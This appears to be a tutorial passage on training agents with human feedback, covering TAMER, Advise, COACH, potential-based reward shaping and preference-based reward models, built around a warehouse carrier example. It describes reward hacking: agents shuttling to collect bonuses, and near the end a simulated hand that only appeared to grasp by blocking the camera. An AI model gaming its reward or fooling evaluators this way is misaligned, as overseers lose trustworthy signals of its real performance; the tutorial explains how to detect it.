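In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people teach a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Sophie used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each situation, and treated people's signals as rewards. Participants used the mouse to send a number between −1 and 1. They could also click on an object to show that a message was about it, but the software didn't use this information. All but one participant successfully taught the task.

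The instructions described the messages as feedback, but many people used the messages to tell Sophie what to do next. Fifteen of the 18 people rewarded the bowl or tray while it sat empty on the shelf, which made sense only as a hint to pick it up. For eight people, fewer than half of the messages about objects concerned the object Sophie had last used.

On average, 69.8% of signals were positive. Most people already favoured positive signals in the first quarter of training, before Sophie performed well, so her improvement can't explain the preference. Some said in interviews that they thought she would learn better from encouragement. People may also have stopped giving blame because Sophie did not visibly react to it.

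People also changed how they taught. Feedback became more frequent over the first three quarters of training, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected it to become rarer. Participants gave an average of 0.77 signals per action overall, and said they gave more feedback once they saw it was working. Many stopped clicking on objects when this seemed to have no effect.

Praise shrank in Ho and colleagues' dog experiments, but this is compatible with Thomaz and colleagues' result. Ho and colleagues measured how strongly people praised a correct step when they had to respond to every move, while Thomaz and colleagues counted how often people chose to respond.

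A trainer can separate some of these messages by providing a button for each. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, by Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, cites later work by Thomaz and Breazeal in which adding an encouragement button made people less likely to use the feedback button to encourage. The carrier could have one button for "well done", another for "keep going" and a third for "do this next".

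### TAMER: predicting the person's signal

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). TAMER assumes that a person who says "good" has already considered where the action will lead, so the agent does not need to add up future praise. It learns to predict the signal each action would receive and takes the action with the highest prediction.

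In its basic form, TAMER describes an action in a situation by a list of numbers $\phi(s,a)$, called features, and predicts the signal as a weighted sum:

$$\hat H(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$$

All the weights $w$ start at zero. The agent then repeats these steps:

1. Take the action with the highest $\hat H(s,a)$.
2. Read the person's signal $h$. If it is zero, leave the weights alone.
3. Otherwise, calculate the error, $h - \hat H(s,a)$.
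4. Update the weights, $w \leftarrow w + \alpha \, (h - \hat H(s,a)) \, \phi(s,a)$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change.

The shuttling carrier now delivers the box, because in cell 3 it predicts 0.3 for stepping right and 0 for stepping left. It usually does not need to try actions at random, because blame lowers the prediction for a bad action until another action has a higher one. Random exploration is still useful if the trainer does not know about some of the good actions.

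TAMER ignores silence because the trainer may be distracted, or may have stopped because the agent is good enough.

#### Which action did the person mean?

When an agent acts several times a second, the person's signal arrives after it has already done something else. TAMER therefore shares each signal among recent actions, according to how likely each was to be the target. If $f(x)$ is the probability density of a delay of $x$ seconds, an action that lasted from $t_2$ to $t_1$ seconds before the signal gets the credit

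$$c = \int_{t_1}^{t_2} f(x)\,dx$$

For one of their tasks, Knox and Stone assumed that all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds were equally likely. If the carrier acts every 0.15 seconds and the packer's "good" arrives just as an action ends, the credit is as follows:

| Time before the signal | Credit |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 seconds | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds | 0.375 |
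| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds | 0.375 |

The most recent action gets no credit, because the packer could not have reacted to it yet. The software multiplies each action's features by its credit, adds the results, and uses the total in place of $\phi(s,a)$ in the error and the update.

This handles reaction time but not guidance. If the packer says "good" to encourage a move that the carrier has not made yet, TAMER credits whatever the carrier was doing half a second earlier.

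#### What TAMER achieved

Nine people trained agents to play Tetris. After two practice sessions, their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by the third game. A comparable method that learned from the game's own reward cleared 5 lines by then and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Other methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games.

Another 19 people trained a simulated car to rock back and forth until it could climb a hill. Their agents beat a reinforcement learning agent tuned to learn quickly. For the first five runs, they also beat one tuned for longer training, but after that the two performed about equally. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the rest.

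TAMER helps most at the beginning, when the agent knows nothing and mistakes have serious consequences. Most Tetris trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further.

### Advise: treating the signal as evidence

People sometimes praise the wrong action. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues) introduced an algorithm called Advise, which treats each signal as uncertain evidence about whether an action is right. Policy shaping generally means using feedback to change the agent's choice of action directly, without turning the feedback into a reward.

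Advise assumes that a teacher judges each action correctly with probability $C$. It counts how often the teacher has approved of an action in a given situation and subtracts the number of disapprovals. If the difference is $\Delta$ and the action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, the probability that it is right is

$$P_c(a) = \frac{C^\Delta}{C^\Delta + (1-C)^\Delta}$$

With a teacher accuracy $C$ of 0.8 and two net approvals, the probability is $0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04)$, or about 0.94. Two net disapprovals give 0.06. If $C$ is 0.5, the teacher is guessing and the probability stays at 0.5 however often they respond.

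The agent also learns from the task reward with Q-learning, which gives its own probability $P_q(a)$ of choosing each action. It multiplies the two and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$P(a) = \frac{P_q(a)\,P_c(a)}{\sum_{b} P_q(b)\,P_c(b)}$$

Suppose Q-learning still gives right, wait and left equal probability in cell 2. Two net approvals for stepping right, with no feedback on the other actions, raise its probability from 0.33 to 0.48. If waiting and stepping left also have two net disapprovals each, the probability of stepping right rises to 0.89. The task reward can later outweigh weak or mistaken feedback.

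The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. If $C$ is 0.8, five net approvals give a probability of 0.999. But if the packer praises the same wrong move five times because the second robot is hidden from view, the five approvals repeat one mistake. A lower $C$ gives some protection, since five net approvals at 0.6 give a probability of only 0.88.

#### Human teachers and the meaning of silence

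Cederborg and colleagues tested Advise with 26 people and $C$ set to 0.7. The participants watched recordings of Pac-Man and pressed one key for correct actions and another for bad ones. Agents then used this feedback while learning over 1,000 games. The table shows average scores on two boards.

| Source of feedback | Easier board | Harder board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
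| People, with no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |

People did better than the simulated teacher, which accepted only one way to win and gave negative feedback on everything else. This advantage would probably shrink against a simulated teacher that accepted several.

Participants stayed silent after 30% of actions. In a second round, Cederborg and colleagues told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence as approval, and the other half that it would take silence as criticism. Telling people that silence meant approval made their feedback less useful, and scores fell to 447 and 371. Telling people that silence meant criticism made little difference, with scores of 459 and 410.

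They also varied how the agent interpreted silence. Agents learned faster when they counted silence as approval, even when it came from people who had been told that it meant criticism. This does not show that silence generally means "good", because the recorded games were much better than random play and an agent gained simply by approving of everything in them. Without any human judgement, an agent given approval for every recorded action did better than one given disapproval for every action. A carrier that makes mostly bad moves early in training would not get the same benefit.

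### COACH: treating the signal as a comparison

TAMER and Advise both assume that an action deserves the same response whether the learner is a beginner or an expert. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption with another virtual dog, which had to reach a goal without crossing forbidden cells.

Participants learned that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good", and saw examples of each. In the first two runs, the dog crossed the forbidden cells, took a safe but slow detour, or took the best route, depending on the group. In the third run, every dog took the detour. The table shows how participants responded to the first step of this detour, on a scale from −50 to 50.

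| Behaviour in the first two runs | Mean response | Median response |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step when it was an improvement and to punish it otherwise. The first group differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. A fixed label cannot explain this, because the step was the same for everyone.

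A pure comparison with past behaviour does not fit perfectly either. A dog that repeats its usual behaviour should then get a response near zero, but people gave it −18.3. They probably compared the dog's behaviour both with its past behaviour and with what they wanted.

#### Why praise should fade

An action's advantage depends on what the learner usually does. Suppose the carrier in cell 2 usually steps right or left, and plays optimally from the next step on, so that the three moves keep their earlier values of 0.9 (right), 0.81 (wait) and 0.729 (left). If the packer's signal is an advantage, it changes as the carrier improves:

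| How often the carrier steps right | Signal for right | Signal for waiting | Signal for left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost never | +0.171 | +0.081 | 0 |
| Half the time | +0.0855 | −0.0045 | −0.0855 |
| Nine times in ten | +0.0171 | −0.0729 | −0.1539 |
| Almost always | 0 | −0.09 | −0.171 |

The packer praises the carrier less for stepping right as this becomes a habit. A packer who is used to seeing the carrier go the wrong way praises it for waiting, but later blames it for waiting. MacGlashan and colleagues show that advantages generally follow both patterns, which animal trainers use deliberately. Once the carrier is competent, it can no longer gain by shuttling back and forth, because steps right earn nothing and steps left earn −0.171.

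In the dog experiments by Ho and colleagues, praise faded more slowly than this and was still positive after seven perfect days. Praise can also fade because the teacher is tired, so the test with identical third runs is better evidence.

#### The algorithm

COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, uses the person's signal $f$ directly as an advantage. If $\theta$ stands for the numbers that determine the policy, the update is

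$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f \, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \pi(a \mid s)$ is the direction that makes the action more likely. Praise moves the policy in that direction, and blame moves it the other way. Actions the agent rarely takes attract fewer signals, and dividing by $\pi(a \mid s)$ compensates for this. Silence counts as zero and changes nothing, which is appropriate if silence means "no better or worse than usual".

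For fast robots, a version called Real-time COACH also does the following at each step:

1. Take an action and add up any signals from the person.
2. Look back $d$ steps to allow for reaction time, and find the direction that would have made that earlier action more likely.
3. Add this direction to a running total, called an eligibility trace, after multiplying the old total by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.
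4. Move the policy along the trace by an amount proportional to the signal.

With $\lambda = 0$, a signal affects only one action. With $\lambda$ near 1, it also affects many earlier ones.

### Three algorithms under three kinds of feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning and a simplified TAMER on a small grid, using simulated teachers. They ran each combination 99 times.

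| Signal from the teacher | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor with $\lambda = 0$, reasonable with $\lambda = 0.9$ |
| Praise for each correct action | Failed, because it avoided ending the run | Learned well, slightly faster than COACH | Learned well |
| Advantages | Mostly struggled, and 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | 29% of runs never improved | Learned best |

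COACH was the most robust, although it needed a different $\lambda$ for the task reward. The simulated teachers gave exact signals without lapses, so the table shows what happens when an algorithm misinterprets perfect feedback.

They also trained a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The trainer sent +1, +4 or −1 with a game controller. COACH looked back six steps, or 0.198 seconds. For +1 and −1, $\lambda$ was 0.95, so credit halved about every 0.45 seconds. For +4 it was 0.9999, so an action from two minutes earlier still got about 70% of the credit.

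COACH learned all five behaviours, each in under two minutes. Three were simple, such as following a ball. The other two built on earlier training. To teach the robot to find a cylinder, for example, the trainer first taught it to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then gave it a +4 for the whole sequence. TAMER learned only the three simple behaviours. One of the researchers gave this demonstration, so it does not show how well a packer would do.

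TAMER often lost behavior it had learned, sometimes because of praise. Suppose the carrier predicts a signal of 3 for waiting, because the packer once pressed "good" three times quickly, and 2 for moving. It waits, and the packer presses once. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the new prediction for waiting is $3 + 0.6 \times (1 - 3) = 1.8$, so the carrier starts to move. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect reliably on the robot. If an action becomes rarer right after praise, the trainer should check whether the software lowers its prediction for that action when a positive signal is smaller than predicted.

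### Where COACH does badly

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can fail to find the best policy whether the signal is a task reward, a label of 1 or 0, or an advantage.

The main reason is that COACH leaves out the discount. MacGlashan and colleagues' proof that COACH converges assumes that early situations count for more than later ones, but the algorithm gives an update at step 10 the same weight as one at step 0.

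Suppose the carrier in cell 0 can put its box on a side table immediately for a reward of 0.8, or take it to the bench for a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bench reward is worth 0.729, so the carrier should use the table. If COACH receives these rewards as feedback and its traces do not decay, it compares 0.8 with 1 and learns to go to the bench.

Shah and colleagues propose a variant called E-COACH. It multiplies the update at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, and its traces do not decay:

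$$e \leftarrow e + \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\gamma^t f\,e$$

E-COACH provably converges for all three kinds of feedback. For task rewards and advantages, this means it follows the same gradient as a standard reinforcement learning method, so it may still stop at a policy that no small change can improve, even if a better policy exists.

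Their proof for labels does not cover the carrier, because it assumes that the learner can keep earning a 1 at every step forever, and the carrier's run ends at the bench. If the carrier gets 1 for each step right and 0 for each step left, delivering from cell 2 is worth $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$, while shuttling is worth 5.26. E-COACH adds up later feedback, so the positive reward cycle returns. The designer can prevent this by counting a 1 at every step after the delivery, which makes delivering worth 10.

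Original COACH has a similar problem if its traces are long, because praise for the next step to the right also strengthens the step to the left that made it possible. Long traces are safer when the signal really is an advantage, because future advantages average zero under the learner's own policy and so add noise to the update without biasing it. A trainer who does not know what the packer means should therefore start with short traces and lengthen them only for a signal that clearly refers to a whole sequence, such as the robot's +4.

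### Finding out what one's own teachers mean

The trainer can test the packers before the carrier learns from them. The packers watch recorded clips of the carrier and respond as they would at work. The software must not react to their responses, so that everyone sees the same behaviour.

The clips should include steps away from the bench as well as towards it. They should also show the same step after several bad runs and after several good ones, and a long series of perfect runs. Each reading of praise predicts a different pattern:

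| Test | Praise as a reward | Praise as a label | Praise as a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the signals around a loop | No profitable loop | Often positive | Positive at first, then zero or negative |
| Show the same step after bad and good runs | Same signal | Same signal | More praise after bad runs |
| Show many perfect runs in a row | Intermediate steps earn little | Praise stays constant | Praise fades towards zero |

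The order of the clips should vary between packers, and the series of perfect runs should be short or include breaks. Otherwise the trainer may mistake a packer's boredom for a comparison. If a packer signals for every harmless position, including steps left along an empty aisle, this suggests that the packer is judging where the carrier is and not what it did.

The same session can show what silence means. Suppose a packer watches 20 correct moves and 20 wrong ones, and is silent after 6 of the correct moves and 12 of the wrong ones, so silence is twice as likely after a wrong move. If a move had an even chance of being right, silence lowers that chance to one in three. If silence is equally common after both kinds of move, the carrier should ignore it. MacGlashan and colleagues describe an algorithm, SABL, that includes such rates in its model of the teacher. If the packer responded to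 the other 22 moves and 18 of those responses were correct, Advise can use a teacher accuracy of about 0.82, or somewhat less if the mistakes all concern the same move.

The trainer can measure delay by including an obvious event, such as a dropped box, and timing the responses. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, but a packer who has to put something down before pressing a button will take longer.

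In a team, the trainer should also use the clips to find out whose behaviour the packer is judging. The trainer can show the carrier waiting in cell 2 while the second robot crosses quickly, then show the same wait while the second robot lingers in cell 3. If the packer's response to the carrier changes, some of the praise or blame belongs to the second robot. Separate buttons for the two robots may solve this. The software should also record where both robots were and which version of the carrier's policy was running, because behaviour rated "better than usual" in the first week may be rated "worse than usual" by the fourth.

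Instructions can change the results. Knox, Taylor and Stone, in *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments*, told 16 students that silence meant neutral behaviour and warned them not to reward actions in advance. After 11 had finished, the researchers also asked the rest to give feedback often, and the agents those students trained did better. The groups were too small to prove that the request was the cause. Still, the packers should hear the same instructions in the test as in training.

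The final check is to train a separate carrier with each plausible algorithm, using live feedback from the same packers, and then count the boxes each carrier delivers to the bench when nobody is giving feedback. The trainer should compare deliveries rather than praise received, because Ho and colleagues' participants taught some dogs to stay on the path without teaching them to enter the house.

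## Adding guidance to a task reward

The carrier receives its task reward only for deliveries, so the reward cannot mislead it, but the reward is rare. A carrier that starts in cell 0 and picks its moves at random needs 30 steps on average to reach the bench, assuming it stays in place when it backs into the end of the aisle. If the bench were in cell 40, it would need 2,460. Every move earns 0 until the first delivery, so the carrier learns nothing before then.

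Reward shaping gives an agent extra reward on the way to its goal. The obvious bonus, one for each step in the right direction, made the carrier in the previous section shuttle between cells 2 and 3. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards can be added without changing which policy is best. Their result explains a failure that Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a bicycle. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the start. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in lecture slides with the same title as the 1999 paper.

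### An extra reward that cancels out

The designer first gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which says roughly how promising the state is. A step from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the extra reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the agent's own discount. Over a run of $T$ steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] + \dots$$

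The agent gains $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ when it arrives in $s_1$ and loses the same amount when it leaves. This happens in every state between the first and the last, so only two terms survive:

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the run ends in a state with a potential of 0, the first term is 0. If the run never ends, $\gamma^T$ shrinks towards 0, and the term vanishes as long as the potentials are bounded. Either way, every policy that starts in $s_0$ loses the same amount, $\Phi(s_0)$, so the ranking of policies and the best policy stay the same.

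For the carrier, let $\Phi$ be 0.3 times the cell number, and 0 at the bench because the run ends there. With a discount of 0.9, the steps earn:

| Step | Extra reward | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 2 to cell 3 | $0.9 \times 0.9 - 0.6 = +0.21$ | 0 |
| Cell 3 back to cell 2 | $0.9 \times 0.6 - 0.9 = -0.36$ | 0 |
| Cell 3 to the bench | $0.9 \times 0 - 0.9 = -0.9$ | 1 |

Delivering from cell 2 is worth $0.21 + 0.9 \times (1 - 0.9) = 0.3$. A round trip to cell 3 and back is worth $0.21 - 0.9 \times 0.36 = -0.114$, so repeating it forever is worth $-0.114 / (1 - 0.81) = -0.6$. Without the extra reward, delivering is worth 0.9 and repeating the round trip is worth 0. The extra reward therefore lowers both values by exactly 0.6, the potential of cell 2.

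Giving the bench a potential of 1.2 would break the guarantee, though a designer may want to do it because the −0.9 for reaching the bench looks like a mistake. At the side table in cell 0, the carrier can drop its box at once for 0.8, which is better than the discounted 0.729 it would earn at the bench. With a potential of 1.2 at the bench and 0 after the table, going to the bench is worth 1.52, so the carrier ignores the table. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that when software learns the potential, the designer has to impose the required zero potential explicitly, because training will not necessarily produce it.

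Ng and colleagues also proved that, conversely, any other extra reward for moving between states can change the best policy in some task, unless it only rescales the task reward. Such a bonus may still be harmless in a particular aisle, but someone has to show that it is.

### Choosing the potential

Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. With this potential, the task reward and the extra reward for each of the carrier's moves add up to the advantage of that move, so the carrier can identify the best move without looking ahead.

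Nobody knows these values before training, so designers estimate them. In one of the original experiments, an agent crossed a grid on which 80% of its moves went in the direction it chose. The potential was the negative of the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. In another, the agent had to collect flags in order, and the potential depended on how many it had collected.

The theorem does not guarantee faster learning. In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko (2012) gave an agent in a maze a new random potential each time it entered a cell. The agent still found the best route, which was 41 steps long, but it took longer to find it than an agent without shaping.

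They also proved that the potential may keep changing during training, as long as the software uses each state's potential as it stood when the agent was there. This matters when the potential comes from a person who changes their mind. The condition is easy to break in systems that store old steps and train on them again. Bahrpeyma notes that if the software updates the potential of the state the agent entered but not of the one it left, the terms no longer cancel.

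For simple learners, a fixed potential has the same effect as a good starting estimate. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* reports that an agent whose action values start at $\Phi(s)$ makes the same updates as one that starts at zero and receives the extra reward. The two also behave alike if they choose actions by comparing values within a state. A designer with a small table of values can therefore enter $\Phi(s)$ as the starting values and skip the shaping. Shaping is more useful when a large network makes starting values hard to set, or when the potential will change.

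### Combining a person's signal with the task reward

The guidance can come from a packer's praise instead of a formula. Once TAMER has learned to predict the packer's signal, the designer must decide where in the learning process to use the prediction, $\hat H(s,a)$.

*Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) tested eight ways of combining human feedback with the task reward on the simulated hill-climbing car. It used two models of human feedback, one from a typical trainer and one from the best of 19 trainers. Each agent then practised for 500 runs with the task reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) repeated four of the methods and added a second task, balancing a pole on a cart. In the table, $Q$ is the agent's estimate of an action's value and $w$ is the weight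 of the human signal.

| Method | How it uses the signal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Added reward | Adds $w\hat H$ to the task reward | Helped the car, but had no significant effect on the pole |
| Added value | Adds $w\hat H$ to $Q$, both when choosing and when learning | Helped on both tasks, but less than biased choice |
| Biased action choice | Adds $w\hat H$ to $Q$ only when choosing | Beat TAMER alone and reinforcement learning alone on both tasks |
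| Shared control | Takes the action with the highest $\hat H$ with probability $w$ | Also beat both on both tasks |
| Starting estimate | Trains $Q$ to match $\hat H$ before practice | Small, inconsistent gain for the car; not tried on the pole |
| Potential | Uses the highest $\hat H$ in each state as $\Phi$ | Least effect of all eight on the car; not tried on the pole |

Methods that steered the agent's choices did best, and methods that altered what it learned from each step did worse. Biasing the carrier's choices lets it benefit from praise without counting praise as reward. Suppose the carrier has never delivered a box, so all its values are 0, and it predicts praise of 0.3 for stepping right and 0 for anything else. It steps right until it reaches the bench, where it learns the value of a delivery. Shuttling brings it no reward, because praise never enters the value estimates.

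The evidence comes from two small simulated tasks and one learning algorithm, and one of the researchers trained the model for the pole task. Still, biased choice and shared control also did best across a range of weights, so the result does not depend on picking one favorable weight.

Knox and Stone explain the weak result for the potential by arguing that praise mostly reflects which action is better in a given state and carries little information about which states are better. But some teachers seem to judge the learner's state instead, and the test with recorded clips from the previous section can show which kind of teacher a packer is. Biased choice is the better method for a packer who judges actions, but if the packer judges states, the trainer can use those judgements as a potential.

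High starting values can undo the guidance. If every action value starts at 1, the value of a guided step right from cell 2 soon falls towards its true value of 0.9, while the moves the carrier has not tried stay at 1 and look better. Knox and Stone found that almost all their methods worked better when the values started low.

### Fading the signal out

Potential-based rewards can stay in place permanently, but other guidance has to fade because people make mistakes and the agent may become better at the task than they are. In the 2010 experiments, the weight for added reward, biased choice and shared control fell by 2% after each run. At that rate, it halves in 34 runs and drops to 13% of its starting value in 100.

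Suppose the packer once praised the carrier for waiting in cell 2 while the second robot passed, and the carrier now predicts 0.3 for waiting there and 0 for stepping right. The true values are 0.81 for waiting and 0.9 for stepping right. The bias starts with a weight of 1 and outweighs this difference until the weight falls below 0.3, which takes 60 runs. A faster fade would correct the mistake sooner but also discard good advice sooner.

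Reducing the weight of guidance after each run can fail if the guidance keeps the run from ending. In the shuttling example, the added praise becomes too small to make shuttling worthwhile once it falls from 0.3 to about 0.27, which would take only six runs. But a carrier that keeps shuttling never finishes a run, so the weight never falls. The trainer should limit the length of a run or reduce the weight after a set number of steps.

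A single schedule is also unsuitable when the packer can step in at any time. For this case, Knox and Stone (2012) gave each part of the task its own weight. In the carrier's aisle, each cell $s$ would have a trace $e(s)$ between 0 and 1, and the weight there would be

$$w(s) = c \, e(s)$$

where $c$ is the maximum weight. While the packer is training the carrier, each visit to a cell raises its trace by 0.2, up to 1. When nobody is training, all the traces shrink. Praise near the bench then has a strong effect there and none in cell 0, where the packer has never commented.

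Agents trained this way did better than agents that learned from the task reward alone, whether training began at once or after 20 to 25 runs. Even the weakest combination earned almost twice as much on the pole task. However, each condition had only three training sessions, too few for a statistical test, and the trainer was always one of the researchers.

### Shaping a team

A team may have several good solutions. If the carrier and the second robot meet in the aisle, either "carrier first" or "second robot first" works, as long as both follow the same rule. Such an arrangement is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no member can do better by changing only its own policy.

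*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) proved that potential-based rewards leave a team's equilibria unchanged, however many members receive them. If everyone else's policy is fixed, the extra reward subtracts the same amount from the total reward of every policy a member could choose, so the member's best response stays the same.

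They tested this on a small game, which in the aisle would look like this. The carrier first chooses between a long detour and the aisle. In the aisle, each robot picks one of the two rules. Both robots receive the number shown:

| Carrier's route | Both pick the same rule | They pick different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Aisle | +10 | −10 |
| Detour | +9 | +9 |

The equilibria are the detour and the two ways of agreeing in the aisle. Picking different rules is not one, because the carrier would do better to take the detour. Devlin and Kudenko trained 100 pairs of agents with each kind of extra reward:

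| Extra reward | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | To agree, in 72% of cases |
| Potential that favours agreement | To agree, in every case |
| Potential that favours disagreement | To take the detour |
| Plain bonus of 30 for disagreement | To disagree |

Even a badly chosen potential did not make the agents settle on the outcome it favoured, whereas a plain bonus did. But the bad potential changed how they explored, and they ended up at an equilibrium worth 9 instead of 10. With one learner, a poor potential only slows learning, but in a team it can permanently lower the result. The trainer should therefore compare several training runs with and without shaping to see which equilibrium the team settles on.

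The theorem also does not guarantee that a person will accept the arrangement. If the robots settle on "carrier first" and the packer keeps sending the second robot through first, the robots are at an equilibrium of a game that does not describe the packer's behavior.

### Which methods keep the guarantee

By August 2026, guidance that changes during training came from so many sources that Bahrpeyma proposed sorting the methods by what they do to the task reward:

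| What the method does | Example with the carrier | Does the theorem apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Adds to the task reward | A bonus that depends on the cell | Yes, if the bonus comes from a potential |
| Replaces the task reward | A learned score for each run | No |
| Moves the task reward around | Spreading the 1 for a delivery over all the steps | Not without a separate proof |
| Leaves the task reward alone | Biased action choice | No, but the reward still defines the task |

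This sorting is useful for rewards written by language models. In the systems Bahrpeyma describes, including one by Sun and colleagues (2025), the model proposes a reward as code or revises it after seeing how training went. If the agent trains on this code alone, the code has replaced the task reward, and the best policy under the code may not be the best policy for the task. A language model asked to help the carrier could easily write "add 0.3 for every step to the right", the bonus that causes shuttling.

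A safer approach is to keep the task reward and have the model write only the potential, a function that gives each state a number. Ordinary software sets the potential to 0 at the end of a run and calculates $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. The model's mistakes can then slow training but cannot make shuttling better than delivering. Bahrpeyma cites a similar 2026 method by Müller and Kudenko, in which a model that processes images and text updates the potential from preferences between runs. Some designers restrict the model further, to filling in a reward template from a coach's remarks.

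The guarantee concerns the best policy, which a large network may never find. Bahrpeyma reports that adding a constant to the potential improved learning in Müller and Kudenko's experiments with such networks, although in theory it should make no difference. So a trainer still has to watch what the agent does.

### Catching an agent that collects the bonus

Course slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a robot soccer player with a bonus for getting the ball, which can earn more from touching it than from scoring. Its total reward would keep rising as its play got worse. The log should therefore record the task reward and the bonus separately. Here are two carriers that start in cell 2 and receive a plain bonus of 0.3 for each step to the right, with runs limited to 100 steps and no discounting:

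| Logged for each run | Delivers | Shuttles |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 2 | 100 |
| Task reward | 1 | 0 |
| Bonus | 0.6 | 15 |
| Total | 1.6 | 15 |
| Returns to a cell already visited | 0 | 99 |

A trainer who plotted only the total reward would conclude that the shuttling carrier was nine times as good. The clearest warning signs are a bonus that rises while the task reward stays flat or falls, and runs that get longer and keep returning to the same places.

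With a potential, the trainer can also check the software directly. The total discounted bonus for a completed run must equal minus the potential of the starting state, so every delivery from cell 2 should give −0.6. Any other total means the bonus is not what the designer intended, perhaps because the bench has the wrong potential or the software and the learner use different discounts.

If the bonus comes from people, the log should also record who gave each signal, which robot the software credited and how much weight the signal had at the time. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the carrier is getting credit for praise meant for the second robot. As with coaching, the trainer should regularly test the carrier with all guidance turned off, including any bias it adds to the choice of actions. Comparing the carrier with a second one trained for the same number of steps on the task reward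 alone shows whether the guidance helped.

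## Learning from comparisons and from advice in words

The packer can tell the software more by choosing between two recorded runs or saying a sentence than by pressing the "good" or "bad" button. The software then has to interpret the choice or the words.

### From choices to a reward model

A reward model, usually a neural network, learns from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. It gives each step a number so that the clips people prefer get higher totals. If $R(\sigma)$ is the predicted total for clip $\sigma$, the probability that the person prefers the first clip is

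$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{R(\sigma_1)}}{e^{R(\sigma_1)} + e^{R(\sigma_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\sigma_1) - R(\sigma_2))}}$$

This is the exponential choice formula from earlier, with two options and $\beta = 1$. If the first clip scores 2 and the second scores 1, the model predicts that the packer will prefer the first with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores.

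Training minimises the log loss on the person's answers, as behaviour cloning does on a teacher's actions. The loss is 0.31 if the packer picks the first clip and 1.31 if the packer picks the second, in which case the correction to the scores is 2.7 times as large. If the packer picks the first clip nine times out of ten, the scores settle about 2.2 apart, since $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$.

Earlier researchers had learned from rankings on small problems. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made the idea work with large neural networks, and most later work starts from their version. Three processes run at the same time:

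1. The agent practises and trains to maximise the predicted reward.
2. The software picks pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and a person chooses the better one, calls a tie or skips the pair.
3. The reward model trains on all the answers so far.

They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This lowers the 73% to 71% and caps the predicted probability of any answer at 95%, which limits how much one mistaken answer can distort the scores.

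People took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison. With 700 comparisons per task, the method performed almost as well as training on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The agent never got past the first level of one game, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that they also spent two hours writing a reward by hand for the same trick, which produced a less elegant flip.

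### Agents that learn to look good

A reward model learns what the evaluator approves of, which may differ from what the evaluator wants. OpenAI describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

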